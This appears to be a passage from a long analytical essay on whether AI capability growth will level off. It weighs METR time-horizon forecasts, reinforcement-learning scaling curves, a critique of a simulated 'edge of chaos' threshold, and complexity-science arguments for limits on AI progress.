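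The airspeed record kept rising after individual technologies reached their limits, but eventually it levelled off too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, it rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, with each replaced by a better one as it neared its limits. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory support to develop a successor. A forecaster who correctly identified the ceiling for propellers would still have badly underestimated later airspeeds. Extending the overall trend would have given better forecasts for decades before it also failed.

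So the disagreement with METR is largely about whether AI will have another advance as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that METR's forecast amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, and that curve fitting can't settle whether they will.

### The models that came next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the single logistic's ceiling by doubling its height at that point, in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours 18 minutes on METR's original tasks. The curve fits the horizons with a typical error of about five minutes, so in June it must have been roughly at or below GPT-5's horizon, which puts its ceiling at no more than about five hours.

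METR's later estimates use an enlarged task suite, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Dividing by 1.55 as a rough correction reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 8, and Claude Mythos Preview's from at least 16 hours to more than 10. Mythos Preview is the stronger evidence against a five-hour ceiling, because the interval for Opus 4.6 extends below five hours. Together, the two estimates make that limit very hard to defend. Astral Codex Ten lists the projection of a five-hour ceiling first among mistaken plateau forecasts, including ones about birth rates and solar power.

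The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards. AI models released before then can't be used to tell the two projections apart. If METR's line passed near GPT-5 and doubled every 207 days, both projections were at about 7 hours in early July. Mythos Preview was already above that, but this doesn't show that it exceeded the two-part model's ceiling. Reasoning was at its inflection point in June 2026, so further gains from it could at most double the horizon. Base ability was well past its own inflection point, so further gains from it could less than double the horizon. Together, these gains could have put the ceiling anywhere up to about 28 hours.

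Later evidence counts against a plateau on that schedule. GPT-6 Astra kept the Epoch Capabilities Index on trend in September 2026, and METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities in its November update. However, it is early to rule out a gradual slowdown only a few months after the predicted inflection, and METR has no reliable time-horizon estimate for Astra on the old tasks.

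None of this rules out a higher ceiling. Suppose the horizon levels off at 167 hours, the one-month target in METR's forecast. Opus 4.6 would then have reached only 7% of the ceiling, and an exponential would be 8% too high at that point. At 16 hours it would be 11% too high, still far too small a difference for METR to detect. A sceptic can legitimately raise the ceiling when new data rule out the old one, but a forecast that doesn't give a specific number isn't much use, because no data could show it to be wrong.

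### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, compared curves without choosing between hours and log hours. It used a Bayesian form of item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index. In this model, average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The post tried four curves for how ability grows over time. A linear rise in ability means an exponential rise in the horizon.

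The four shapes fitted METR's enlarged suite about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were similarly accurate. The dates below are for a 50% time horizon, with 95% intervals.

| Ability trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
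| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

(The post takes 125 years from a forecast by the AI Futures group of when AI could fully automate programming. Its one-month dates are later than those in the previous section, probably because it counts a calendar month of about 730 hours instead of 167 working hours.)

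The quadratic and power-law curves imply super-exponential growth. They reach a one-month horizon within a year of the linear trend, but reach a 125-year horizon about two to two and a half years before it. The saturating curve fits the past as well as the others but almost never reaches even a one-month horizon. The post also includes a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

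Equal scores don't make the curves equally likely. The held-out results are scattered among the ones used for fitting, so the test mainly measures how well each curve fills gaps in past data rather than how well it predicts later results. Combining the curves into one forecast requires other evidence or a prior judgment about how plausible each shape is.

A METR researcher replied that the post had left out older models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a linear trend or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted all four curves with the older data and found that their scores still differed by only about 3 points. However, the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth trend captured well.

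METR staff objected more strongly to a second claim, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The post distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. At the 80% level, the average success rate on random tasks is lower than the success rate on a task of average difficulty, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For the newest model discussed in the replies, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post's model gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one.

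METR staff pointed out that their curve pools all tasks of similar length, so it already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. The author withdrew the claim that METR measures success on average tasks but did not accept that it measures success on random ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had mistaken errors in researchers' estimates of how long tasks take people for real differences in difficulty. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks doubtful, but the dispute doesn't affect the finding that several curve shapes fit equally well.

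A bend in the horizon also need not mean a bend in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, whose reanalysis revealed the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, also found that ability scores, suitably rescaled, follow almost the same trend as METR's horizons on the current tasks. But difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If much longer tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, the horizon could flatten while ability keeps improving steadily. If they are hardly any harder, the horizon could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

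### Ceilings that experiments can find

Forecasters can't rerun the history of AI with more compute to see where it levels off, but developers can do this for a single training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. They fitted

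R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of answers that are correct after C GPU-hours of training.
- R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain.
- B sets how steeply performance rises.

This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time. If B is 1.7, close to the fitted value in the longest run, the model reaches 91% of its eventual gain at four times C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

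Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer each of these problems 16 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early training often didn't follow the curve.

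For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued to 100,000. They compared the curve with a power law that also has a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is another fitted constant.

| Curve | GPU-hours used for the fit | Predicted ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 1,500–50,000 | 1.00 |
| Power law | 5,000–50,000 | 0.74 |
| Logistic | 1,500–50,000 | 0.645 |
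| Logistic | 5,000–50,000 | 0.645 |

Performance levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to later parts of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The two formulas are almost identical when C is far above C_mid, so the wrong forecasts came from the middle of the curve, where the formulas differ. On a larger model, a logistic fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also gave good predictions up to 45,000.

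These are good forecasts, though they extend the data only two- or threefold. Khatri and colleagues chose the logistic partly because it worked better in their own experiments, so the long run isn't a fully independent test of the formula. They also searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out the power law's value of 1.00. But the best value was well inside that range, so the limits probably made little difference.

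The experiment has several advantages over METR's chart. Khatri and colleagues kept the model, training problems and method the same as they increased compute, whereas every point on METR's chart is a different model with different training. The fit to their longest run used about 75 measurements. They also repeated one training run three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, while METR's time horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. Most importantly, they could keep training until the curve visibly flattened.

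The fitted ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and changing the setup often moved it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers and training on more problems at a time both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. A method that looks better early in training can also have a lower ceiling, so it may be a worse choice for a long run.

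*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) separates changes that can raise the ceiling, such as better data, better answer checking and longer context, from changes that mainly help a model approach it faster. This division is useful but imperfect. The primer puts numerical precision in the second group, but Khatri and colleagues found that it raised the ceiling in one training method and made little difference in another.

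Even in controlled experiments, a logistic fit can't identify the ceiling reliably unless the run reaches saturation, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Only the smallest model in that study, with 20 million parameters, had enough data for the full logistic fit. For the rest, the study fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which describes the rise but has no ceiling.

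In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both curves on two reinforcement-learning runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. One run used only mathematics problems and the other also included programming. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, where the two were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its results. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

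Cheng and colleagues show mathematically why the fits look so alike. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning makes the AI more likely to choose strategies that work, and both curves closely approximate the resulting improvement over a limited part of training. A good fit to that part is therefore not evidence for or against a ceiling later in training.

Whether a curve levels off can also depend on the scale of measurement. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) measured performance with Elo ratings, which are used for chess players and have no maximum. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the trend could be reliably extrapolated over up to a hundredfold increase in compute. This is compatible with the plateau that Khatri and colleagues found, since the tasks and systems differ and a share of correct answers, unlike a rating, can't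 pass 100%.

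## A simulated complexity threshold for AI

The saturating curves in the previous section slow gradually as they approach a ceiling. A critical threshold would be much harder to anticipate, because a system could improve steadily until it reached the threshold and then change abruptly. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI may have such a threshold. They argued that AI systems become more complex as they become more capable, and that past some level of complexity their performance might turn erratic or stop improving. They simulated this scenario and built a method for detecting it. A revised version of the paper was published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2026.

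### Criticality and the edge of chaos

The hypothesis borrows the concept of criticality from physics. A critical point, such as the temperature at which iron stops being magnetic, lies at a continuous transition between two phases. In a network of neurons, activity dies out in one phase and grows uncontrollably in the other. If each active neuron activates b others on average, activity changes by a factor of b^100 after 100 steps.

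- b = 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the original activity.
- b = 1 leaves activity unchanged on average.
- b = 1.1 multiplies it by about 14,000.

A network is subcritical if b is below 1, critical if b equals 1, and supercritical if b is above 1. A signal can cross a critical network without fading or swamping everything else, which may help the network process information.

The "edge of chaos" is the boundary between orderly and chaotic behaviour. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast the gap between two such states grows. It is positive in a chaotic system, zero at the edge and negative in an orderly system, where the gap shrinks.

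The best-known evidence that brains operate near a critical point comes from John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz, who recorded bursts of activity, called neuronal avalanches, in cultured rat cortex. The avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −3/2, so an avalanche ten times as large was about 32 times rarer. On average, activity in one region set off activity in one neighbouring region, so b = 1.

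*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) objects that a power law doesn't prove criticality. Neurons use up energy when they fire and recover it slowly. In simulations, this slow recovery produced power laws over a threefold range of timescales, not just at one critical point. If researchers slowed the recovery in living tissue, a power law caused by criticality should quickly disappear, while one caused by slow recovery should persist.

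In *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, Beggs (2022) answered other critics, who had argued that a standard model of the cortex does not carry the most information near its transition. He found that it does, as long as random inputs don't drive it too strongly. The dispute continues, and in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, Erdi and Ribeiro (2026) still list what would count as definitive evidence among the open questions.

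The edge of chaos has been disputed in computing too. Norman Packard used simulated evolution to find rules for cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule. The task was to determine whether a row started with more 1s than 0s, and Packard reported that evolution favoured rules near the edge of chaos. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1993) ran a similar experiment, got very different results and concluded that Packard's interpretation was wrong.

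The evidence is more direct for artificial neural networks because researchers can measure everything inside them. Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, measured how strongly small changes grow as they pass repeatedly through a network. Two simple image classifiers had their lowest loss on new images near the edge of chaos. Further training pushed them into the chaotic phase, where they kept improving on the training images but not on new ones (overfitting). Susnjak and colleagues use this result to argue that going past the critical point damages a network.

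However, two more advanced designs in the same study started on the chaotic side and moved towards the edge as they improved. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, found a similar pattern across 80 image classifiers from the past decade. All were supercritical, and the more accurate ones tended to be closer to the critical point. Measures of criticality explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for measures of size. This is awkward for the threshold hypothesis, in which growing capability pushes a system into instability. In these networks, better performance went with less of it. (Language models might behave differently from image classifiers.)

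### How the simulation works

Susnjak and colleagues used benchmark scores as a stand-in for complexity. They simulated these scores and did not measure the internal dynamics of any network. They used agent-based modelling, in which a program gives each of several "agents" a rule to follow and records what they do together. Here each agent is a benchmark, and its state is a score, P, between 0 and 1.

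1. Create 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmarks and give each a random starting score between 0 and 0.7.
2. Calculate the system's complexity, C, as the average score.
3. While C is below 0.8, change each score to P + g/(1 + P). The gain, g, comes from a normal distribution with a mean between 0 and 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01.
4. When C is above 0.8, change each score to P + v·z. Here z is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, and v is a volatility factor.
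5. Move any score that leaves the range back to 0 or 1.

Below the threshold, a gain of 0.025, the middle of the range for the mean gain, raises a benchmark score of 0.60 by 0.025/1.60 = 0.016, to 0.616. The same gain adds 0.014 to a score of 0.79, so progress slows only a little before the threshold. At this rate, an average that starts at 0.35 takes about 28 steps to reach 0.8. The steps don't correspond to a fixed length of time.

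Above the threshold, the preprint defines v in two different ways. In the theoretical framework, v = e^(1 + (C − 0.8)/0.8), so v is at least 2.72 and grows as C rises further above 0.8. In the description of the experiments, v is a fixed random number between 0 and 1 for each benchmark. The preprint gives no value for s, so the table below assumes s = 0.02. It also assumes an average score of 0.84 and a benchmark score of 0.85, and shows the effect of noise one standard deviation above or below zero.

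| Source of v | v | Score after positive noise | Score after negative noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical framework | 2.86 | 0.907 | 0.793 |
| Description of the experiments, taking v = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.840 |

The expected change is zero in both rows, but the swings are almost six times as large in the first. Anyone trying to reproduce the results from the text alone would have to guess which one Susnjak and colleagues used, though they have published their code.

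In the simulated runs, the average score rises steadily to 0.8, and then the runs drift apart. They drift apart most with two benchmarks and least with 20, because independent random changes partly cancel out when averaged. With 20 benchmarks, the random variation in the average is about a third as large as with two.

### Detecting the change

Susnjak and colleagues also wanted a way to tell from benchmark scores alone that a system had crossed the threshold. Their method is to look for a sudden change in how widely the scores vary.

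1. Align the simulated runs so that they all cross 0.8 at the same step.
2. At each step, calculate the standard deviation of the scores from the beginning of the run up to that point.
3. Calculate how quickly this standard deviation is changing.
4. Raise an alarm when the rate of change passes a cut-off.
5. Adjust the cut-off so that as many alarms as possible come within ten steps after the crossing.

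They tuned the cut-off on one set of simulations and tested it on 100 new ones for each number of benchmarks. They repeated both steps 20 times.

| Benchmarks | Correct detections, tuning runs | Correct detections, new runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 61.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 96.4% | 95.5% |

The results on new runs are close to those on the tuning runs, so the cut-offs aren't badly overfitted. Detection improves with more benchmarks because each one adds another measurement of the same change.

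The tuning procedure can stop too early. It raises the cut-off by 0.0001 and checks whether accuracy changes. Because accuracy depends on a count of alarms, such a small increase often has no effect. The procedure then treats the slope as zero and stops, possibly at its first guess. Trying a range of cut-offs and keeping the best would have been simpler and more reliable.

A bigger problem is that every simulated system crosses the threshold. The test counts an alarm before the crossing as an error, but the accuracy figures don't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm about a system that keeps improving without ever becoming unstable. Developers also couldn't tune the cut-off for real AI, because that requires examples of systems known to have crossed a threshold. Susnjak and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers could apply the approach to existing benchmarks immediately.

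### What the journal version adds

In the journal version, also titled *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) compare their detector with two established techniques. The first is cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far measurements exceed their expected value, subtracting a small allowance for noise each time. If the allowance is 1 point and the alarm sounds at a total of 5, a single measurement 2 points too high adds only 1, but five in a row trigger the alarm. This makes CUSUM good at detecting small changes that persist.

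The other technique estimates Lyapunov exponents. Susnjak and colleagues report that the two methods together can detect different kinds of instability, from abrupt shifts to gradual increases in volatility. That is an improvement because nobody knows what form instability in AI would take.

A Lyapunov exponent is poorly suited to the simulation in the preprint. When v is fixed, the rule above the threshold adds noise that doesn't depend on the score. If two copies of a benchmark start 0.01 apart and receive the same noise, they stay 0.01 apart until one reaches 0 or 1. The gap doesn't grow, so the exponent is zero and the system is noisy rather than chaotic. An exponent estimated from the scores alone could still be positive, because noise in a short series is easy to mistake for chaos.

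In the journal version, Susnjak and colleagues also connect the hypothesis to the "jagged capability frontier" of language models, which can solve some very hard problems yet fail at apparently easier ones. They argue that this unevenness illustrates the kind of performance boundary that criticality could sharpen. However, their simulation concerns scores that fluctuate over time, and a model can be uneven across tasks while performing consistently on each. Unevenness also appears well below 0.8, as with GPT-5, which scored 57% on the tests in *A Definition of AGI*.

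### Assumptions behind the result

The simulation's main results follow from its assumptions. Susnjak and colleagues call the 0.8 threshold "an arbitrary marker" and say they did not derive it from data. The average stops growing there because the noise above the threshold has a mean of zero, and the scores become volatile because volatility is built into the rule. A threshold of 0.6 would produce the same changes at 0.6. With no threshold, the average would take roughly another 15 steps to approach 1, then stop because no score can exceed 1.

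Taken literally, the equations don't allow a lasting collapse, because if the average falls below 0.8, the growth rule applies again and pushes it back up.

The comparison with physics is also weak. A magnet has a critical point because its atoms influence their neighbours, without anyone specifying the phase change in advance. The preprint describes a general function for influence between agents, but the update equations don't include it. Benchmarks affect one another only through their average, which determines the rule they all follow. Susnjak and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour partly to "complex interactions", but the equations that apply above the threshold contain only noise. They concede that treating capabilities as independent oversimplifies real AI systems and that future models should include dependence between them.

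The measured complexity also depends on the choice of benchmarks, but a real critical point would have to depend on the system itself. Suppose a model averages 0.9 on ten tests, which puts it past the threshold. If researchers add ten harder tests on which it averages 0.1, its complexity falls to 0.5 and it is back in the stable region, although the model has not changed. Researchers add harder tests all the time as older ones saturate.

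AI may also have passed the 0.8 threshold on older tests several years ago. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a study of how people come to depend on AI, divides AI scores by expert scores in several fields. The average ratio rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The comparison with the threshold is rough, because these are ratios to human performance and not raw scores. But METR's time horizon has since grown from a few minutes to at least 16 hours, which is hard to reconcile with progress halting at about that level. Susnjak and colleagues did not offer 0.8 as an estimate for real AI, but without such an estimate the hypothesis makes no prediction that anyone can check.

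The high detection rates therefore show that the method can usually find a change that its designers built into the simulation. They aren't evidence that real AI systems undergo such a change.

Other researchers use the same vocabulary for very different ideas. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) studies the complexity of training data by comparing language models trained on different cellular automata. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a system supercritical if its improvements lead to further improvements. In its fastest scenario, the time from AGI to superintelligence falls from 72 years to less than half a year. Crossing a critical point therefore means instability in one model and runaway progress in another, because the modellers made different assumptions about what happens beyond it.

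### The plateau that the authors expect

Susnjak and colleagues describe their simulations as hypothetical and state their main assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of the simulations, which are still useful for working out what instability might look like in benchmark data. But it doesn't justify their claim to have "provided evidence for inherent limits" to current AI systems.

Their forecast for language models doesn't depend on the simulation. For several reasons, they think these models are more likely to plateau than to become complex enough to cross a critical threshold.

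- Language models spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, however difficult the question is.
- Training to predict text rewards shortcuts that give the right answer without any real understanding.
- The supply of high-quality text is limited, and text captures only part of human intelligence.
- One study found that steady gains in a model's grasp of a concept required exponentially more examples of it.

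The argument about fixed computation soon became outdated. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced two months after the preprint, still use roughly the same computation for each token, but they can write many more tokens when a problem is hard. In the addition task described earlier, DeepSeek's reasoning model could do far longer sums than the ordinary version.

The finding about examples has held up better, but it describes diminishing returns rather than a ceiling. Complexity theory doesn't help to determine whether developers can keep supplying exponentially more data, because that depends on resources.

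### Do real models become erratic?

A convincing test of the hypothesis would need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. The network's branching parameter or Lyapunov exponent might work. Researchers would have to name a critical value in advance and show that several families of models became less stable after passing it. They would also have to use the same tests on every model and run each model many times. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so any instability should appear between repeated runs or between successive versions.

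Such instability should be easier to notice at high scores, because ordinary random variation should shrink as scores approach 100%. If a model has the same independent chance of success on each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points when that chance is 50% and 3 points when it is 90%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on two benchmarks and measured reliability separately from accuracy. One of their twelve measures is the consistency of results on repeated attempts at the same task. For a task with success rate p, it is

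consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. Even a slight improvement contradicts the threshold hypothesis, which predicts that reliability will get worse. Critics of AI progress can still fairly cite the small gain as a problem for anyone who wants to use agents unsupervised.

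In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to the predicted instability. They usually gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which comes from making the same mistake consistently, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

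Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while variance falls from 0.20 to 0.12, the share due to variance rises from 50% to 60%. The larger Qwen3 models performed better overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers or allowing more reasoning reduced the share of error due to variance.

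The pattern of Qwen3 errors also differs from the simulated one, in which every benchmark becomes volatile once the average score is high. The errors became more consistent on easy questions, where scores are highest, and any move towards erratic errors was on the questions the models found hardest.

Both studies first appeared in early 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models released later that year. GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results show that average performance was still improving in September. But those results don't measure how much Astra varies from one run to the next, so high average scores could hide a loss of consistency.

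## Other ceilings argued from complexity and physics

Susnjak and colleagues chose where to put their threshold. Other arguments for a ceiling have a firmer basis, such as a theorem about large networks, measured scaling exponents or the laws of physics. Several appeal to complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. Two established models from that field show how much the conclusion about a ceiling depends on a model's inputs.

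### When large networks become unstable

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked, in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, whether having more species and more connections makes an ecosystem steadier. He considered n species near an equilibrium. Each would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If x_i is the distance of species i from equilibrium, then

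dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ a_ij·x_j

The first term pulls the species back and the sum adds disturbances from the others, with a_ij the effect of species j on species i. When n is large, the random effects can amplify some combination of disturbances at a rate of about σ√(nC). The system is almost certainly stable if this is less than the rate of return:

σ·√(n·C) < 1

For 100 species with σ = 0.2, disturbances die out if each species interacts with fewer than 25% of the others, and grow if it interacts with more. The left side is 0.89 at 20% and 1.10 at 30%.

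Size alone doesn't cause the instability. If each species keeps about 20 connections, the left side stays at 0.89 however many species there are. May also noted that random systems are more likely to be stable when their interactions fall into separate blocks.

To apply the condition to AI, researchers would have to define the components, count them, and measure how many pairs interact, how strongly, and how fast each component recovers from a disturbance. They would also need an equilibrium, but a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and nobody has identified a resting state to which it returns. A large group of AI agents that read one another's messages would be a better candidate, because researchers could measure how much one agent's error changes what the others do. But instability in such a group would not limit what each agent can do, and the group's designers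 could reduce the number of connections.

### Growth that levels off or runs away

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) found that, across cities, many quantities Y follow a power law in population N, Y = Y₀·N^β. The exponent β was 0.83 for road surface, 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents. A city with twice the population therefore tends to have 1.8 times the road surface and 2.4 times the new patents.

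They then assumed that a city spends what it produces on maintaining its people and adding new ones:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Here R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person per unit of time, and E is the amount needed to add one. The table shows a made-up example with Y₀ = 2, R = E = 1 and a starting population of 1.

| β | Population at time 1 | At time 1.3 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
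| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | Levels off at 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | Grows exponentially |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 140 | Infinite at time 1.39 |

With β below one, production per person falls as the city grows, until maintenance uses up everything the city produces. With β above one, production per person rises and growth accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. No city can grow infinitely large, so growth must give way to stagnation or collapse unless an innovation changes the constants and restarts the process. The city is bigger at each restart, which brings the next crisis sooner, so innovations have to come faster and faster.

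In AI, N could be the stock of computing hardware, Y the revenue or research progress it yields, and R and E the costs of running and expanding it. The exponent would show whether doubling the hardware yields more or less than double the output. Bettencourt and colleagues could compare many cities at a single point in time, but only a few companies train leading models, and their technology changes as they grow. That makes it very hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods.

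Complexity science alone doesn't favour a ceiling on AI progress. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply it to AI and emphasise feedback loops, failures that spread between connected systems, and abilities that appear without warning. They compare the sudden appearance of abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. In their analogy, crossing a threshold gives a model new abilities, whereas in the simulation by Susnjak and colleagues it made performance erratic.

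Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, forecasts a decline in the complexity of human society. He identified 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023, and treated them as equally important. He defined the complexity that a milestone adds as inversely proportional to the time until the next one, then fitted a bell-shaped curve that peaks at milestone 13.75. AI's value can't be calculated until the next milestone comes, so his data stop at number 13 and the whole decline lies beyond them, which is the same problem as estimating a ceiling from early data. His earlier work had also expected the next milestone around 2033, ten years after the date he now gives to AI.

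### Is reliability too expensive?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, accept that larger models keep improving, but argue that scaling them until they are reliable enough for science would take too many resources.

1. A model's error falls as a power of the resources put into it, with an exponent of about 0.1 at best.
2. Cutting the error tenfold then takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, it takes 10^20 times as much.
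3. Most scientific work needs far fewer errors than today's models make.
4. Scaling therefore can't deliver that reliability at any realistic price.

For comparison, Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5. Cutting its error tenfold takes a hundred times the computation, which scientists already consider slow.

Coveney and Succi also propose a reason for the small exponents. To learn anything complicated, a network has to turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that don't. Complex systems often produce distributions in which extreme values are fairly common, and estimating those accurately takes much more data. Large data sets also contain many correlations that arise by chance. The explanation is plausible, but they don't derive the value 0.1 from it, and they concede that the balance between learning and error depends heavily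 on details.

The first step is the weakest because it treats training loss as if it were the error rate on useful work. Coveney and Succi themselves call this "not entirely correct" and note that slightly mispredicting the next word often does no harm. They also leave out reasoning models, for which they consider loss an even poorer guide.

The 2020 exponents also describe total loss, including the part that no model can remove. With the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, a tenfold cut in the reducible loss takes about 400,000 times the compute, instead of ten billion times. If training compute kept growing four- to sixfold a year, it would increase by that much in seven to nine years. The required increase is still very large, but it is not a ceiling while compute is growing exponentially.

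In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), Succi, Coveney and Hansen reply to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which explains fast power laws by the way models pack many concepts into limited space. They argue that including the irreducible loss weakens the case for fast scaling. As a model approaches this floor, each increase in resources has a smaller effect on total loss, so the measured exponent shrinks towards zero.

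The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. At Chinchilla's scale, the exponent for total loss against compute is only about 0.014. A perfect predictor would have an exponent of zero, because its loss would already be at the floor. So a tiny exponent for total loss can mean either that a model is improving very slowly or that it has little left to improve.

The two sides also disagree about what sets the exponent. Succi and colleagues use a version of the earlier theory about resolution, in which the exponent is about 4/d for data that vary in d independent ways. Any data set with d above 40 then has an exponent below 0.1, and they put d at about 100 for language models. The exponent is even smaller if the target changes abruptly instead of smoothly, as velocity does in a turbulent fluid.

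Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that general features of the network fix the exponents for loss above the floor at 1/3 for model size and data and 1/6 for compute. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute, which is close to the Chinchilla estimates. In their account, better designs and data can still lower the constant in front of the power law, and halving that constant would reduce the loss as much as using 64 times the compute. They acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more verification.

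Direct measurements of reliability are better evidence for judging the claim than loss is, but the results are mixed. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found that larger models tend to give less uncertain answers and are better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that larger models "fail more confidently" and that problems such as made-up facts persist with scale. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability rose only slightly over two years, which supports the concern behind Coveney and Succi's argument, though not their estimate of the resources required.

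The question itself can also limit reliability. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that no model can exceed the reliability that the available context permits. If a user asks when their train leaves but doesn't name the station, a bigger model can't know the answer unless it can ask the user or look it up. Majumdar separates uncertainty caused by missing context from ambiguity in the task itself, which more context doesn't remove. Both limits apply to people too, so neither puts a ceiling on AI below human level.

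### Can anyone model a complex enough system?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, however much money or computing power is available.

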